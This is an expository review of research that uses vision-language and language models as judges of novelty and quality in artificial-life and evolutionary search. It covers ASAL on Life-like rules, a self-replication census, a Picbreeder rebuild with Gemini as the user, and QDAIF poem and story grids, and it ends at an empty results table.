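θ* = arg min over θ of E_T [ max over T′ < T of ⟨z(T), z(T′)⟩ ]

For each frame, the program records its similarity to the most similar earlier frame. It averages these similarities over the run and selects the simulation with the lowest average.

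An illumination search builds a varied collection of simulations by comparing them with each other. It starts with 8,192 simulations. Each round adds 32 altered copies, then removes the 32 least novel members one at a time. The least novel member is the one whose CLIP embedding has the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbours, so the method is in effect novelty search on CLIP embeddings. In Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time, the search found many forms that resemble cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, it rediscovered flocking and also found groups that snake or circle.

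### The open-endedness score on three frames

Suppose two simulations each produce three frames, with invented similarities. Run A keeps changing. Run B changes and then returns to its starting state.

| Run | Frames 1 and 2 | Frames 1 and 3 | Frames 2 and 3 | Highest for frame 2 | Highest for frame 3 | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
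| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Frame 1 has nothing to be compared with, so the score is the average of the other two frames. Run B does worse because its third frame is identical to its first, and taking the maximum over the whole history penalises a simulation for repeating earlier frames. If the program compared each frame only with the one just before it, run B would score 0.80, almost level with run A.

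The formula measures novelty but not learnability, so a slide show of unrelated photographs would score very well. ASAL's safeguard is the choice of simulation. A Life-like rule consists of only 18 choices and cannot store a slide show, so any variety has to come from running the rule. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that a system free to set every pixel of a video would be the most expressive of all but useless for studying how complexity emerges.

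The embedding helps with random noise, such as static on a screen. Two frames of noise differ in nearly every pixel but look the same to a person. An image model is likely to place them close together, and noise would then get a poor score.

### Scoring every Life-like rule

Kumar and colleagues ran their open-endedness search only on the Life-like rules. There are 262,144 of these, few enough to score them all without a search algorithm. They ran each rule from 256 random starts for 2,048 steps on a 64-by-64 grid, and the score used 32 frames from each run. The total was about 2.1 billion frames, far more than people could look at.

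The Game of Life ranked in the top 5% of rules by open-endedness score. This is a sensible check because people recognized the Game of Life as unusually rich decades before CLIP existed. But it is only one rule, and a score unrelated to interestingness would still place it in the top 5% one time in twenty. The top 5% also contains about 13,000 rules, and no one has established how many of them a person would find as absorbing as the Game of Life.

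The other support for the ranking comes largely from CLIP. Kumar and colleagues plotted the paths of three rules through CLIP's embedding space. The rule with a good CLIP score travels further than the Game of Life, while a rule chosen by comparing pixels settles down. They also mapped all the rules by their CLIP embeddings, and the best-scoring ones form a small, isolated cluster. One would expect both results when the same model supplies the score and the plots. Kumar and colleagues also observed that the top rules neither freeze nor become disordered, which is more independent evidence, though informal.

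Kumar and colleagues left out Lenia and Boids because early experiments suggested that both have trouble sustaining novelty. They also left out neural cellular automata, which they suspected were too expressive and might yield no meaningful structure. A flexible enough system could presumably get a good score with a succession of unrelated images, like the slide show.

### What "human-aligned" rests on

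The ASAL paper describes its measurements as "human-aligned", and supports the phrase mostly with earlier research in which the features of image networks matched people's judgements of similarity. Kumar and colleagues collected no human ratings of their own, and the appendix adds only settings, training curves and more pictures.

The ASAL paper tests whether the choice of model matters by replacing CLIP in the illumination search on Lenia and Boids, first with DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without captions, and then with raw pixels. In a comparison of the resulting collections by eye, CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at producing the kinds of variety a person would recognise, and both were clearly better than pixels. The comparison did not cover the open-endedness score, so there is no equivalent evidence on whether DINOv2 would rank the Life-like rules in a similar order.

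Pixel differences can be a poor measure of how simulations differ. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, point out that an object moving from one corner to another changes many pixels without changing the simulation's behaviour. They therefore also use an image model to compare the later stages of simulations. But they call it a proxy and warn that pictures of cellular automata or sparse particles may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The distances it gives between such images may then be noisy, or may reflect visual features that have little to do with how the system works.

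In a small but encouraging check in the ASAL paper, the CLIP embedding of a Lenia simulation stopped changing when the simulation appeared to stop moving. CLIP's embeddings can evidently distinguish movement from stillness in that case, but this is much easier than distinguishing an interesting rule from a merely busy one.

### A census of self-replication

Because the Life-like rules form a fixed list, other researchers can measure other properties of the same rules and compare results. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested all 262,144 rules for patterns that multiply. Yin ran each rule from two random starts for 256 steps, taking a snapshot every 64 steps. A rule passed if the number of separate patterns kept rising or if copies of one pattern accumulated. Yin calls this pattern proliferation and found it in 20,152 rules, or 7.69%.

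Proliferation is a loose criterion, so Yin applied two stricter tests to a sample of 1,000 rules that had passed. In runs twice as long, 978 passed again. For each of these, the program searched for a pattern that multiplies when placed alone on an empty grid, then deleted single cells from it to check whether it still multiplied. HighLife differs from the Game of Life only in that a dead cell also comes alive with six living neighbours. In that rule, one seed pattern grew into eight, but deleting a single cell stopped it from multiplying. In 203 of the 978 rules, at least half of these deletions prevented replication. Multiplying the pass rates gives an estimate that the pattern's structure is necessary for copying it in 1.56% of all Life-like rules, or about 4,100.

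Yin found a rank correlation of −0.002 (p = 0.24) between ASAL's open-endedness scores and proliferation, the looser measure. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.498, no better than guessing.

Errors in the census are unlikely to account for this. Many rules that showed no proliferation may just have needed more time, because 66% of a sample of them met the same thresholds when Yin re-ran them for 512 steps. Mislabelled rules weaken a correlation, but with 262,144 rules even a much weaker one should have been visible. However, a rank correlation can miss a relationship that isn't a steady rise or fall. For example, it would be near zero if proliferating rules were concentrated in the middle of ASAL's ranking.

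The result is not very surprising, because a rule that fills the grid with copies of one shape soon produces frames that look alike, so successful replication can lower the novelty of the images. Yin notes that many self-replicating rules are visually repetitive. Other rules produce varied images without copying anything. Searching for either visual novelty or self-replication therefore doesn't particularly help to find the other.

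The open-endedness score may still succeed at its own task, which is to find simulations that keep looking new. Kumar and colleagues never proposed it as a detector of replication, and a researcher who wants replication can specify it in a target search, as with the prompts "one cell" and "two cells". Showing that the score fails would require evidence that people watching the top-ranked rules don't find them persistently new, and the census involved no such viewers.

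The finding matters more for anyone who uses the score to look for life. Nisioti and colleagues describe an evolutionary view on which a system implements life if it shows multiplication, variation and heredity. On that view, the search is partly for replication, which the open-endedness score does not help to find. Measurements of the rules and their behaviour predict replication much better. Replicating rules tend to keep the total number of living cells steadier from step to step, and a statistical model that combines this with four other features reached an AUROC of 0.85. Yin fitted that model to the census labels, an advantage the ASAL score did not have, but the gap between 0.85 and the score's 0.50 is large.

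### What the rendering leaves out

CLIP receives only pictures, so anything they omit, including events between frames, cannot affect the score. If 32 frames are spaced evenly over 2,048 steps, they are about 64 steps apart. The most common flashing shape in the Game of Life repeats every two steps, so it would look motionless in frames taken exactly 64 steps apart. Drawing the system also involves choices. The cells of a neural cellular automaton hold lists of numbers with no natural appearance, so ASAL may have to search for a way to draw them as well as for the rule. A change in the score could then come from the drawing rather than the underlying system.

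Akhtyrchenko and colleagues propose a measure that uses the movements or state changes of a simulation's parts instead of pictures. It computes how differently the parts are behaving at each moment, then how much that difference varies when averaged over shorter and longer stretches of time. They tested it on artificial cases where the right answer was known. Motionless particles scored zero, and particles in uniform random motion scored close to zero. Two groups moving steadily at different speeds also scored low, because their difference never changes. A blob that split into separately moving groups scored highest.

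They also applied the measure to all the Life-like rules, and they argue that an explicit formula has the advantage of being connected to physical theories of complexity. They have not compared it directly with ASAL, and their preliminary attempts to compare it with scores of that kind were inconclusive. The measure is also a return to the hand-written formula, with the risk that it doesn't match what people find interesting.

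### ASAL++: a second model proposes the targets

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-3, a small Google model that takes both images and text, to propose new targets for ASAL's target search. The system, ASAL++, starts with a human prompt such as "a caterpillar" and uses ASAL to find a Lenia simulation that matches it. It then gives Gemma-3 a video of the result and instructs it to propose a next target that is significantly different from the past and leads to interesting lifelike behaviour. ASAL searches for that target, starting from the best settings so far, and the cycle repeats. Gemma-3 judges what is interesting as part of generating the proposal, as OMNI-EPIC's task generator does.

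Baid and colleagues tried two versions. In one, each search targets only the newest prompt. In the other, a single simulation must match all the prompts in order. Their measure of success, which is close to ASAL's score, was one minus the highest CLIP similarity between a frame and any earlier frame, so higher is better. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts and compared the last simulation with the first, which is ordinary ASAL with a human prompt.

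With only the newest prompt as the target, the score rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 (standard error). It rose for seven prompts and fell for "a slime mould" and "a microbe". Baid and colleagues stress that the average is more than two standard errors above zero, but with only nine prompts, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the individual results runs from about zero to 0.019. With the whole sequence as the target, there was no detectable gain (0.002 ± 0.004).

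The gain of 0.009 is hard to interpret. The average score was 0.052, so a typical frame had a similarity of about 0.95 to its closest predecessor. The gain is nearly a fifth of that average score, but it changes the similarity by less than one hundredth, and nobody has tested whether a viewer would notice.

It is also unclear whether Gemma-3's prompts caused the gain, because the last simulation in each chain had been through eight times as many optimisation steps as the first. Baid and colleagues did not include a control with random prompts or with eight rounds on the original prompt, either of which would separate the effect of good targets from that of a longer search.

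The score also measures novelty by comparing each simulation only with its own past, so it doesn't capture the differences between simulations, which were the method's most visible effect. In a chain that began with "an extraterrestrial life", a purple travelling shape had vanished by the next round, and later rounds looked nothing like earlier ones.

Gemma-3's proposals leaned strongly towards biology. Starting from "a pepperoni pizza", it produced "pulsating bioluminescence", which has nothing to do with pizza. Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data associates images like Lenia's with biology and cellular automata. Proposals could also become repetitive when the instructions listed all previous prompts. In the chain that began with "a flower", the word "fragment" recurred in the last four rounds. The researchers suggest using larger models and checking future results against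 measures other than the CLIP score.

### Comparisons with people

None of this work compares the open-endedness score with human ratings of novelty. The studies that involve people test related uses of image models, mostly scoring how well a picture matches a prompt.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback*, built a swarm simulation that users steer with phrases. The program adjusts the swarm's settings to raise the CLIP similarity between its images and the phrase. Ten participants compared this with setting the controls by hand, for the prompts "Jellyfish", "Galaxy" and "Eye". The prompted versions had higher CLIP scores and higher participant ratings for all three. The higher CLIP scores were expected because the method optimises them, so the ratings are the more useful result. They suggest that raising the CLIP score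 also gave people more of what they had asked for, but they don't show whether CLIP would rank a set of swarms in the same order as a person.

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) comes closer to that question, though it uses pictures from image generators instead of simulations. The correlation between CLIP's similarity scores and people's ratings of how well each picture follows its prompt was not negligible, but it was clearly below the average of about 0.7 between one person's ratings and another's. Both studies bear on ASAL's target search, but a model could be good at matching pictures to captions and still be poor at identifying which sequences of pictures keep showing something new.

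*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) describes an evolutionary search in which people and a model have the same role, choosing between creatures. The creatures are virtual soft robots made of up to 49 blocks, some of which expand and contract. A larger version of Gemma-3 compares four snapshots of each of two robots and selects the one that moves more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The winners become the parents of the next generation. The program repeats each comparison with the positions swapped and accepts only a consistent choice, to guard against a preference for the top or bottom picture.

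Nine students then did the same job, each with one word and one starting population, making 30 choices in each of 20 generations. In the first generation, they chose from the same pairs as the model. Random choices would match the model's 50% of the time.

| Word | Agreement in each of three trials | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Adorably | 43%, 53%, 33% | 43.3% |
| Weirdly | 77%, 43%, 67% | 62.2% |
| Solemnly | 50%, 57%, 60% | 55.6% |

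Each average covers 90 choices, so luck could easily move it by 10 percentage points either way. Only "weirdly" stands out from guessing, and one of its three trials was below 50%. Over all 270 choices, the model and the students agreed 54% of the time.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose badly. The robots in the first generation are random assemblies of blocks, so there may be little reason to prefer one over another. Only one student judged each population, so Miyazaki and colleagues could not measure how often two people would agree, or how often one person would repeat a choice. The students also worked in Japanese, while the model's instructions were in English, and the words may not mean quite the same thing in both languages.

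After 20 generations, the students' robots and the model's robots had more in common than the individual choices suggest. For "weirdly", both lines produced bodies that spread or split wide open. For "solemnly", both produced squarish bodies that barely moved, although the students preferred solid ones and the model often favoured hollow ones. For "adorably", the students bred shapes resembling animal faces and bodies, while the model bred walking legs or bouncing blobs. A search combines hundreds of choices, so a weak but consistent preference can steer it even when most single choices look like guesses.

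The evidence for this resemblance is mainly the researchers' own description of the robots. They also had the same Gemma-3 model describe each robot in words, then mapped the robots by how similar the descriptions were. The human-bred and model-bred robots lie fairly close together on the map for "weirdly" and "solemnly", but the map is not an independent check because it relies on that same model.

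## Picbreeder: vision-language models in place of human users

Picbreeder, a website on which volunteers bred pictures, left a far larger sample of human taste than the nine students who bred soft robots. It opened in August 2007, and within three years its users had made over 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 pictures, according to Secretan, Beato and colleagues in *Picbreeder* (2011). In 2026, researchers rebuilt the site and replaced its users with a vision-language model, the same kind of model as Gemma-3. This let them compare what people and a model do with the same raw material.

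### How people bred pictures

Each Picbreeder picture comes from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a point's coordinates x and y and its distance d from the centre, and returns the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it for every point produces the picture. Each node applies a simple function. A sine produces stripes because it repeats, and a Gaussian produces two mirror-image halves because it has the same value at x and −x.

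A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program produced the next 15 by altering the networks that generated the parents, sometimes adding a node or a connection, so the pictures could grow more complex. Users could publish a picture they liked. Anyone else could then branch it, breeding new pictures from a copy while the original stayed on the site.

Branching let a search continue long after one person would have lost patience. The average published picture took 20 generations in its own session but 151 counting its ancestors' sessions, and 88% of published pictures branched from an earlier one. The recognizable pictures depended mostly on users' selections. Users found faces, fish, birds and landscapes, but when Secretan and colleagues made random choices for a similar number of generations, the networks produced regular shapes that resembled nothing familiar.

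Users also rated the pictures, and the ratings show that it would have been hard to replace those users with a formula. A picture's average rating correlated only weakly with the number of nodes in its network (0.12) and its total number of generations (0.088). Parents' ratings were also of limited use as a guide. Highly rated pictures had more highly rated offspring than other pictures, but most highly rated pictures came from parents outside the top category. Picbreeder kept every published picture and showed eight random ones on its front page, which gave unpopular pictures a chance to become parents.

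### Why Picbreeder became the standard example

Some Picbreeder users arrived with a picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no goal. The best-known result is a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace it back through 74 generations to ancestors that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People chose the dish because they liked it, and could not have known that it would lead to a skull.

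Woolley and Stanley then set six Picbreeder pictures as targets for the same software, replacing the user with a program that rewarded closeness to the target. The search reached the simpler targets only with much larger networks than the users had needed, and never reached the more complex ones. The pictures it could not recover include the skull and a butterfly, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. The software had already produced these pictures, so the failure came from selecting for resemblance to a target.

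Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reproduced the skull with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error. The copy looked identical but worked differently inside. Changing a single weight in the human-bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the same kind of change in the trained copy only distorted the picture. People who were not looking for a skull had bred a network that could easily be changed to produce other skulls and faces.

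Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, call Picbreeder the canonical example of human-driven open-ended search. It is also practical to replicate, because users had few possible actions and the site recorded the ancestry of the pictures they published. After seven years, it had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

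Comparing a model with Picbreeder's users largely means comparing it with a few enthusiasts rather than a representative sample of people. By 2010, one user had published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the archive, and the ten most prolific users had made over half of the highly rated pictures.

### The Innovation Engine and the pictures that fooled it

The Innovation Engine of 2015 was the first attempt to automate the users with deep learning. Lehman, Risi and Clune describe it in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. It uses an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as "banana" and "basketball". For each category, it stores the picture that the classifier places there with the most confidence. The program repeatedly alters a stored picture, and the new version replaces the stored picture in any category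 where it scores higher. A picture bred for one category can therefore become an ancestor of a picture in another, just as a picture of a dish led to one of a skull on Picbreeder.

Many of the results looked like imaginative versions of real objects, and a university art show accepted the work and gave it an award. But Lehman and colleagues point out that the engine uses a fixed criterion for what is interesting. It has 1,000 slots to fill and does not reward anything outside them.

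Even within the slots, the classifier's confidence could mislead. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the engine's inventors, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), had bred CPPN pictures for high confidence, hoping for recognisable ones. They got many that people could not recognise but the classifier labelled with near-certainty. Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories, so a picture can lie deep inside the "banana" region yet be far from any photograph of a banana.

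Nguyen and colleagues tried to repair the classifier by adding such pictures to its training data as an extra category. This cut the median confidence that newly bred pictures could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures, none of which were in its training data, into the extra category. It had learned to detect pictures made by CPPNs in general, so as a judge it would have rejected most of the recognisable pictures that people had discovered, along with the unrecognisable ones.

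### Gemini as the user

Earle and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google that could in principle recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of things. They followed the original Picbreeder website closely.

A session begins with 100 pictures from the archive, 20 from each of five groups: the top-rated, the best new ones, the most branched, the latest and a random sample. Gemini branches one of them or starts from random networks. It then sees 15 pictures, picks one or more parents and gives a short reason. It can also switch colour on or off and set how strongly the program alters the networks. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title.

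Once the archive holds 100 pictures, a copy of Gemini with no memory of earlier sessions rates a sample of them from 1 to 5 after every five publications. Those ratings determine which pictures are shown as top-rated and best new in later sessions. The same model therefore chooses the parents, publishes the results and determines which of them get more attention. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each set-up with six random seeds. For comparison, they had 9,758 pictures published by people, along with each picture's ancestry.

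The replication differs from the original in how sessions end. Users of the original Picbreeder could stop whenever they liked. Their sessions averaged 22 generations, but half ended within 11 and the longest ran to 765. When Earle and colleagues gave Gemini the same freedom, it published in quick succession, treating minor variations on a picture as worth sharing even after a warning. They therefore fixed each session at 20 generations.

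The other departure from Picbreeder is that the agents are instructed to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", although Earle and colleagues describe them as working without explicit objectives. Picbreeder's human users had no such instruction. The goal is much broader than a single target such as the skull, but it still gives Gemini a reason to pass over an attractive shape that resembles nothing, and the skull's ancestors included such shapes.

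### Four measures of an archive

Earle and colleagues found the human archive more diverse and evocative at a glance, and tried to express that impression in numbers.

Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for things that a picture could show. SigLIP 2, a model of the same kind as CLIP, supplies the embeddings. For each noun, the program finds the picture that matches it best. Writing ⟨n, i⟩ for the similarity of noun n and picture i, the published scores appear to be the average

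R = mean over n of [ max over i of ⟨n, i⟩ ]

Higher is better. A thousand copies of a good fish still count as one fish, since only the best match for each noun matters.

Visual coverage measures how far apart the pictures lie in an embedding space. The program picks 100 representatives, starting with a random picture and always adding the one farthest from those it already has. The score is the distance from the worst-covered picture to its nearest representative:

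r = max over i of [ min over representatives j of dist(i, j) ]

Suppose there are only two representatives, and four pictures lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 6 and 10. The program starts with the picture at 0 and adds the one at 10, which is farthest away. The picture at 6 is now the farthest from its nearest representative, at a distance of 4, so the score is 4. Fifty more copies of the picture at 0 would not change the score. With 100 representatives, a score of r guarantees that the archive contains 101 pictures at least r apart from one another, but in an archive of 2,000, the other 1,899 could all be copies of those.

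Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, another Google model turns the captions into embeddings, and the program measures how far apart the embeddings are.

Tree balance measures how evenly a picture's descendants spread over its branches in the family tree of published pictures. The highest score is not the best, because choosing pictures at random produces a very balanced tree.

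| Set-up | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 100% random actions within sessions | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory of earlier turns | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
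| Memory of 10 turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the full session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the default set-up, Gemini remembers one previous turn, takes no random actions and has no added personality. Its archives were more recognisable than random ones but hardly more varied, since both coverage scores were within the margin of error of the random baseline. Its recall score was closer to the human score than to the random one. Yet the researchers saw a clear difference between Gemini's pictures and the human ones, so recall probably misses much of what makes the human pictures better, such as their sharpness.

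Gemini's six runs show how much its results vary by chance, but the human row comes from a single archive, so nobody knows how much a second human Picbreeder would have differed. Archive size also affects recall, because adding a picture can improve a noun's best match but never worsen it. The human pictures are in order of publication, which allows a fair comparison at 2,000 pictures, but the results table omits the archive size used for its human row.

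### Favourites and near-copies

Default archives usually contained dozens of trivial variations on the same form. In one archive, foxes and fishbones recurred even among the 100 representatives, which the program picks to be as different from each other as possible.

One possible cause, based on the family trees, is that Gemini kept branching from the same few pictures and rarely started afresh. Its trees had a balance of 0.235, compared with 0.363 for people's. Earle and colleagues observed that Gemini always had a clear favourite, even when the set was diverse or mostly noise. Most of Picbreeder's highly rated pictures had parents without high ratings, so a judge that keeps returning to its favourites abandons the kind of lineage that produced most of the human successes.

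People also seem to have taken bigger steps. The researchers traced two similar cars back through their published ancestors. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. Gemini's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car, so most of its steps were between car-related images. The researchers selected this single pair, but it fits the pattern of small variations in the archives.

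Other models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse, both in the researchers' judgment and on semantic recall. The researchers describe it as having "deeper perfectionist fixations", above all on mushroom-like shapes. Its greater general ability evidently didn't make it a better user of Picbreeder. Two small models from Alibaba ended up producing nothing but fine-grained noise.

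The smallest Gemini model, 2.5 Flash-Lite, mostly filled its archives with busy abstract patterns but also bred a skull, less refined than the one humans bred. Earle and colleagues changed the weights of the skull's network one at a time, as Kumar and colleagues had done. The picture changed smoothly and mostly stayed a skull, though no single weight opened a mouth or closed an eye. In this respect, the network is closer to the human-bred one than to the trained copy. The cause could be that both the model-driven and human searches grew networks step by step, rather than anything about the model's choices.

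### Noise, memory and personalities as remedies

Earle and colleagues reasoned that people sometimes choose on a whim, so they replaced some of Gemini's actions with random ones. With 25% of actions random, both coverage scores rose and recall held steady, but the pictures looked less sharp. Tree balance hardly changed, so the noise did not correct the favouritism. More noise lowered recall. When every choice within a session was random, Gemini still chose what to branch from and rated the results, and the researchers noticed a few recognisable forms. Recall was 0.082 in that setting and 0.080 for the random baseline, a difference too small to confirm that Gemini's limited role had an effect.

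Memory had less predictable effects. With no memory, Gemini published duplicates, and both coverage scores fell well below those of random choice. Letting it remember one turn fixed much of this. Letting it remember ten brought the scores down again, and archives from several runs filled with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above, a subject almost absent from the other set-ups. The researchers suspect that a model with a long record of its own reasoning starts to reinforce goals it set earlier.

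Giving Gemini memory of the full session restored coverage to about the default level, but that set-up also included instructions to explain how its picture differed from the most similar one in the archive and not to publish anything redundant or boring. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of memory from that of directly requesting novelty.

The most effective remedy was to give the simulated users different personalities. A newer Gemini model wrote 1,000 traits, such as a fondness for the texture of overlapping feathers or a search for a picture of jealousy, and one was added at random to the instructions for each session. With 100 traits, recall matched the human score and coverage rose, but with only ten, visual coverage fell slightly. One of the ten was a search for the dry red of terracotta, which led to a large set of almost identical red squares being published.

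Earle and colleagues suggest that the number of traits matters because it changes how often a session displays pictures made under its own trait. With ten traits, each accounts for about a tenth of the archive, so roughly ten of the 100 pictures on display are likely to come from earlier sessions with the same trait, and the model can return to them. With 1,000, each trait gets about two sessions per run, so the model rarely sees pictures made under its current trait. It has to build on pictures that a different taste produced, as Picbreeder's users usually did. This explanation is tentative because they have not ruled out that 1,000 traits also divide the archive into many small territories.

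### How unreadable patterns can raise the score

With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage reached 0.734, compared with 0.730 for people, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.013. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in those archives were busy, mostly grey patterns in which the researchers could see nothing recognisable. Such patterns were rare in the other set-ups. An archive of 2,000 pictures would contain 200 to 400 of these patterns. Since 101 widely spaced captions are enough for a high score, their captions could account for all 101.

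The captions could make the measure overstate how much pictures without a clear subject differ. Gemini has to write a sentence about every picture, including these. Two pictures of a fish will get similar sentences, but two tangles of lines might get, to invent an example, "a cathedral seen through rain" and "the wiring of an old radio". Those sentences are far apart in meaning, so the measure would treat the pictures as very different even if they looked much the same to a person.

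Noise alone doesn't have this effect, or the random baseline would have scored higher than 0.692. Unlike random patterns, these were selected generation after generation in sessions with particular tastes, such as for signs of jealousy or a siren. Earle and colleagues suspect that the result resembles the pictures that fooled classifiers in 2014, and that one pattern may have evolved over many sessions until it satisfied several tastes at once. They propose captioning each picture repeatedly to see whether the description changes, but have not done so. Some of the patterns may have a simpler origin, because one trait specified the look of bad television reception.

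As with ANNECS-OMNI, the same kind of judge both selects the results and measures them. Gemini 2.5 Pro breeds the pictures and writes the captions, so the score can count the model's misreadings as ideas. The model does less well on visual coverage, which uses a version of SigLIP 2 adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. On that measure, the archives with 1,000 personalities scored 0.665 against 0.681 for people, a gap of four standard errors.

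Captions from an unrelated model would be a useful check, though perhaps not a complete one. In the 2014 experiments, a classifier with a different design gave the same label to only about a fifth of the pictures bred to fool the first. But when Nguyen and colleagues bred pictures to raise the average confidence of three classifiers, the pictures still reached at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories. A second model is more useful for measuring a finished archive than as another judge during the search, because a search that uses both as judges can find pictures that score well with both.

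### Comparing archives instead of choices

The researchers had the impression that the human archive is better, but they knew which pictures people had made. Blind ratings would test this impression and could also show which of the four measures to trust. Earle and colleagues recommend studies with human judges but did not run one. They also compared finished archives rather than individual decisions. Miyazaki and colleagues had people and a model choose between the same pairs of robots, but there is no comparable figure for how often Gemini and a Picbreeder user would pick the same parents from the same 15 pictures.

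The 1,000 personalities are also a weak substitute for 1,000 people. One Gemini model simulates them all, using traits that another Gemini model wrote, so a blind spot in the first model can affect every personality.

All the evidence comes from CPPN images, which are smooth, abstract and unlike most photographs. They may be unusually easy to misread, and so may the cellular automata that ASAL shows to CLIP. Gemini might judge stories or robot designs more reliably. Longer runs might also change the results, but an archive as large as the human one would cost about $10,000 with full memory of each session, and Earle and colleagues had already spent around $150,000 on Gemini.

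## Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback: evolving poems and stories under a model's judgement

The Innovation Engine kept the best picture it could find in each of 1,000 categories. Researchers call this approach quality-diversity search because it looks for good examples of many different kinds of artifact. The search stores artifacts in a grid, where each cell stands for one kind and holds only the best example so far. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, a candidate competes only with the artifact already in its cell. It enters the grid if it scores higher or if the cell is empty.

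The program therefore has to judge which cell each candidate belongs in and how good it is. Both are easy to compute for a robot sorted by height and scored on speed, but not for a story sorted by genre and scored on merit. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a system, QDAIF, in which language models make both judgements and also write the texts.

### How the grid works

The poems are stored in a grid with 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). In each round, the program picks a poem from the grid at random and prompts GPT-4 to write a new one inspired by it, in a different genre and tone. GPT-4 then classifies the new poem under the closest genre and tone, and rates its quality from 1 to 10.

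Suppose the grid has only four cells (the ratings in this example are invented). GPT-4 rewrites the dark haiku as a limerick and rates the limerick 7. The tone GPT-4 assigns to the limerick determines what happens next.

| Cell | Before | If GPT-4 labels the limerick dark | If GPT-4 labels it happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy haiku | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Dark haiku | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Happy limerick | Empty | Empty | 7 |
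| Dark limerick | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 21 | 22 | 28 |

The total, called the QD score, is the usual measure of success. A dark limerick replaces a slightly worse one and adds 1 point, while a happy limerick fills an empty cell and adds 7. A mistake about the category can therefore raise the total more than a real improvement in quality.

After 200 rounds, QDAIF had an average QD score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for generating 200 separate poems and 99 for rewriting the same starting poem each time. QDAIF still left some cells empty, including limericks, so the researchers told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for. That version did about as well as asking for good poems of randomly chosen genres and tones. With a capable model writing the poems, most of the gain seems to have come from naming the categories rather than from evolving the poems.

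Somebody also has to choose the categories. When the researchers sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero, many neglected how the two interacted. The number of cells also limits how long the search can keep finding new kinds of text. In one experiment, the researchers added a second axis halfway through a run, and the final score approached that of a run with both axes from the start. They suggest that a language model could propose new axes, but they chose this one themselves.

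### What human readers thought

The human study covered short stories and opinion pieces about eating vegetables, but not poems. For these texts, one language model wrote new candidates after reading a few from the grid, and another judged them. The program asked the judge a yes-or-no question about the text's quality or relevance and turned the probability of "yes" into a score between 0 and 1. It placed the text in one of 20 cells along a line using the probabilities of answers such as "romance" and "horror".

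Six annotators, all co-authors or their colleagues, read 140 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them read each text, rated its quality from 1 to 5 and assigned it to one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. The two quality ratings for a text differed by 0.9 points on average.

When assigning categories, the model agreed with an individual annotator 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators chose the same category, the model matched them 82% of the time, or 95% if that category was not the neutral one. Disagreements were mostly about borderline texts.

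To compare methods, the researchers computed a human QD score for each set of five texts. They averaged the quality ratings within each category that readers found in the set, added the averages and divided by the maximum of 15. A set with all three categories, each averaging 4, would score 12/15, or 0.80. If readers found only two categories, each still averaging 4, the set would score 8/15, or 0.53.

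| Method | Human QD score | Average human rating, out of 5 | Model's agreement with people on category |
|---|---|---|---|
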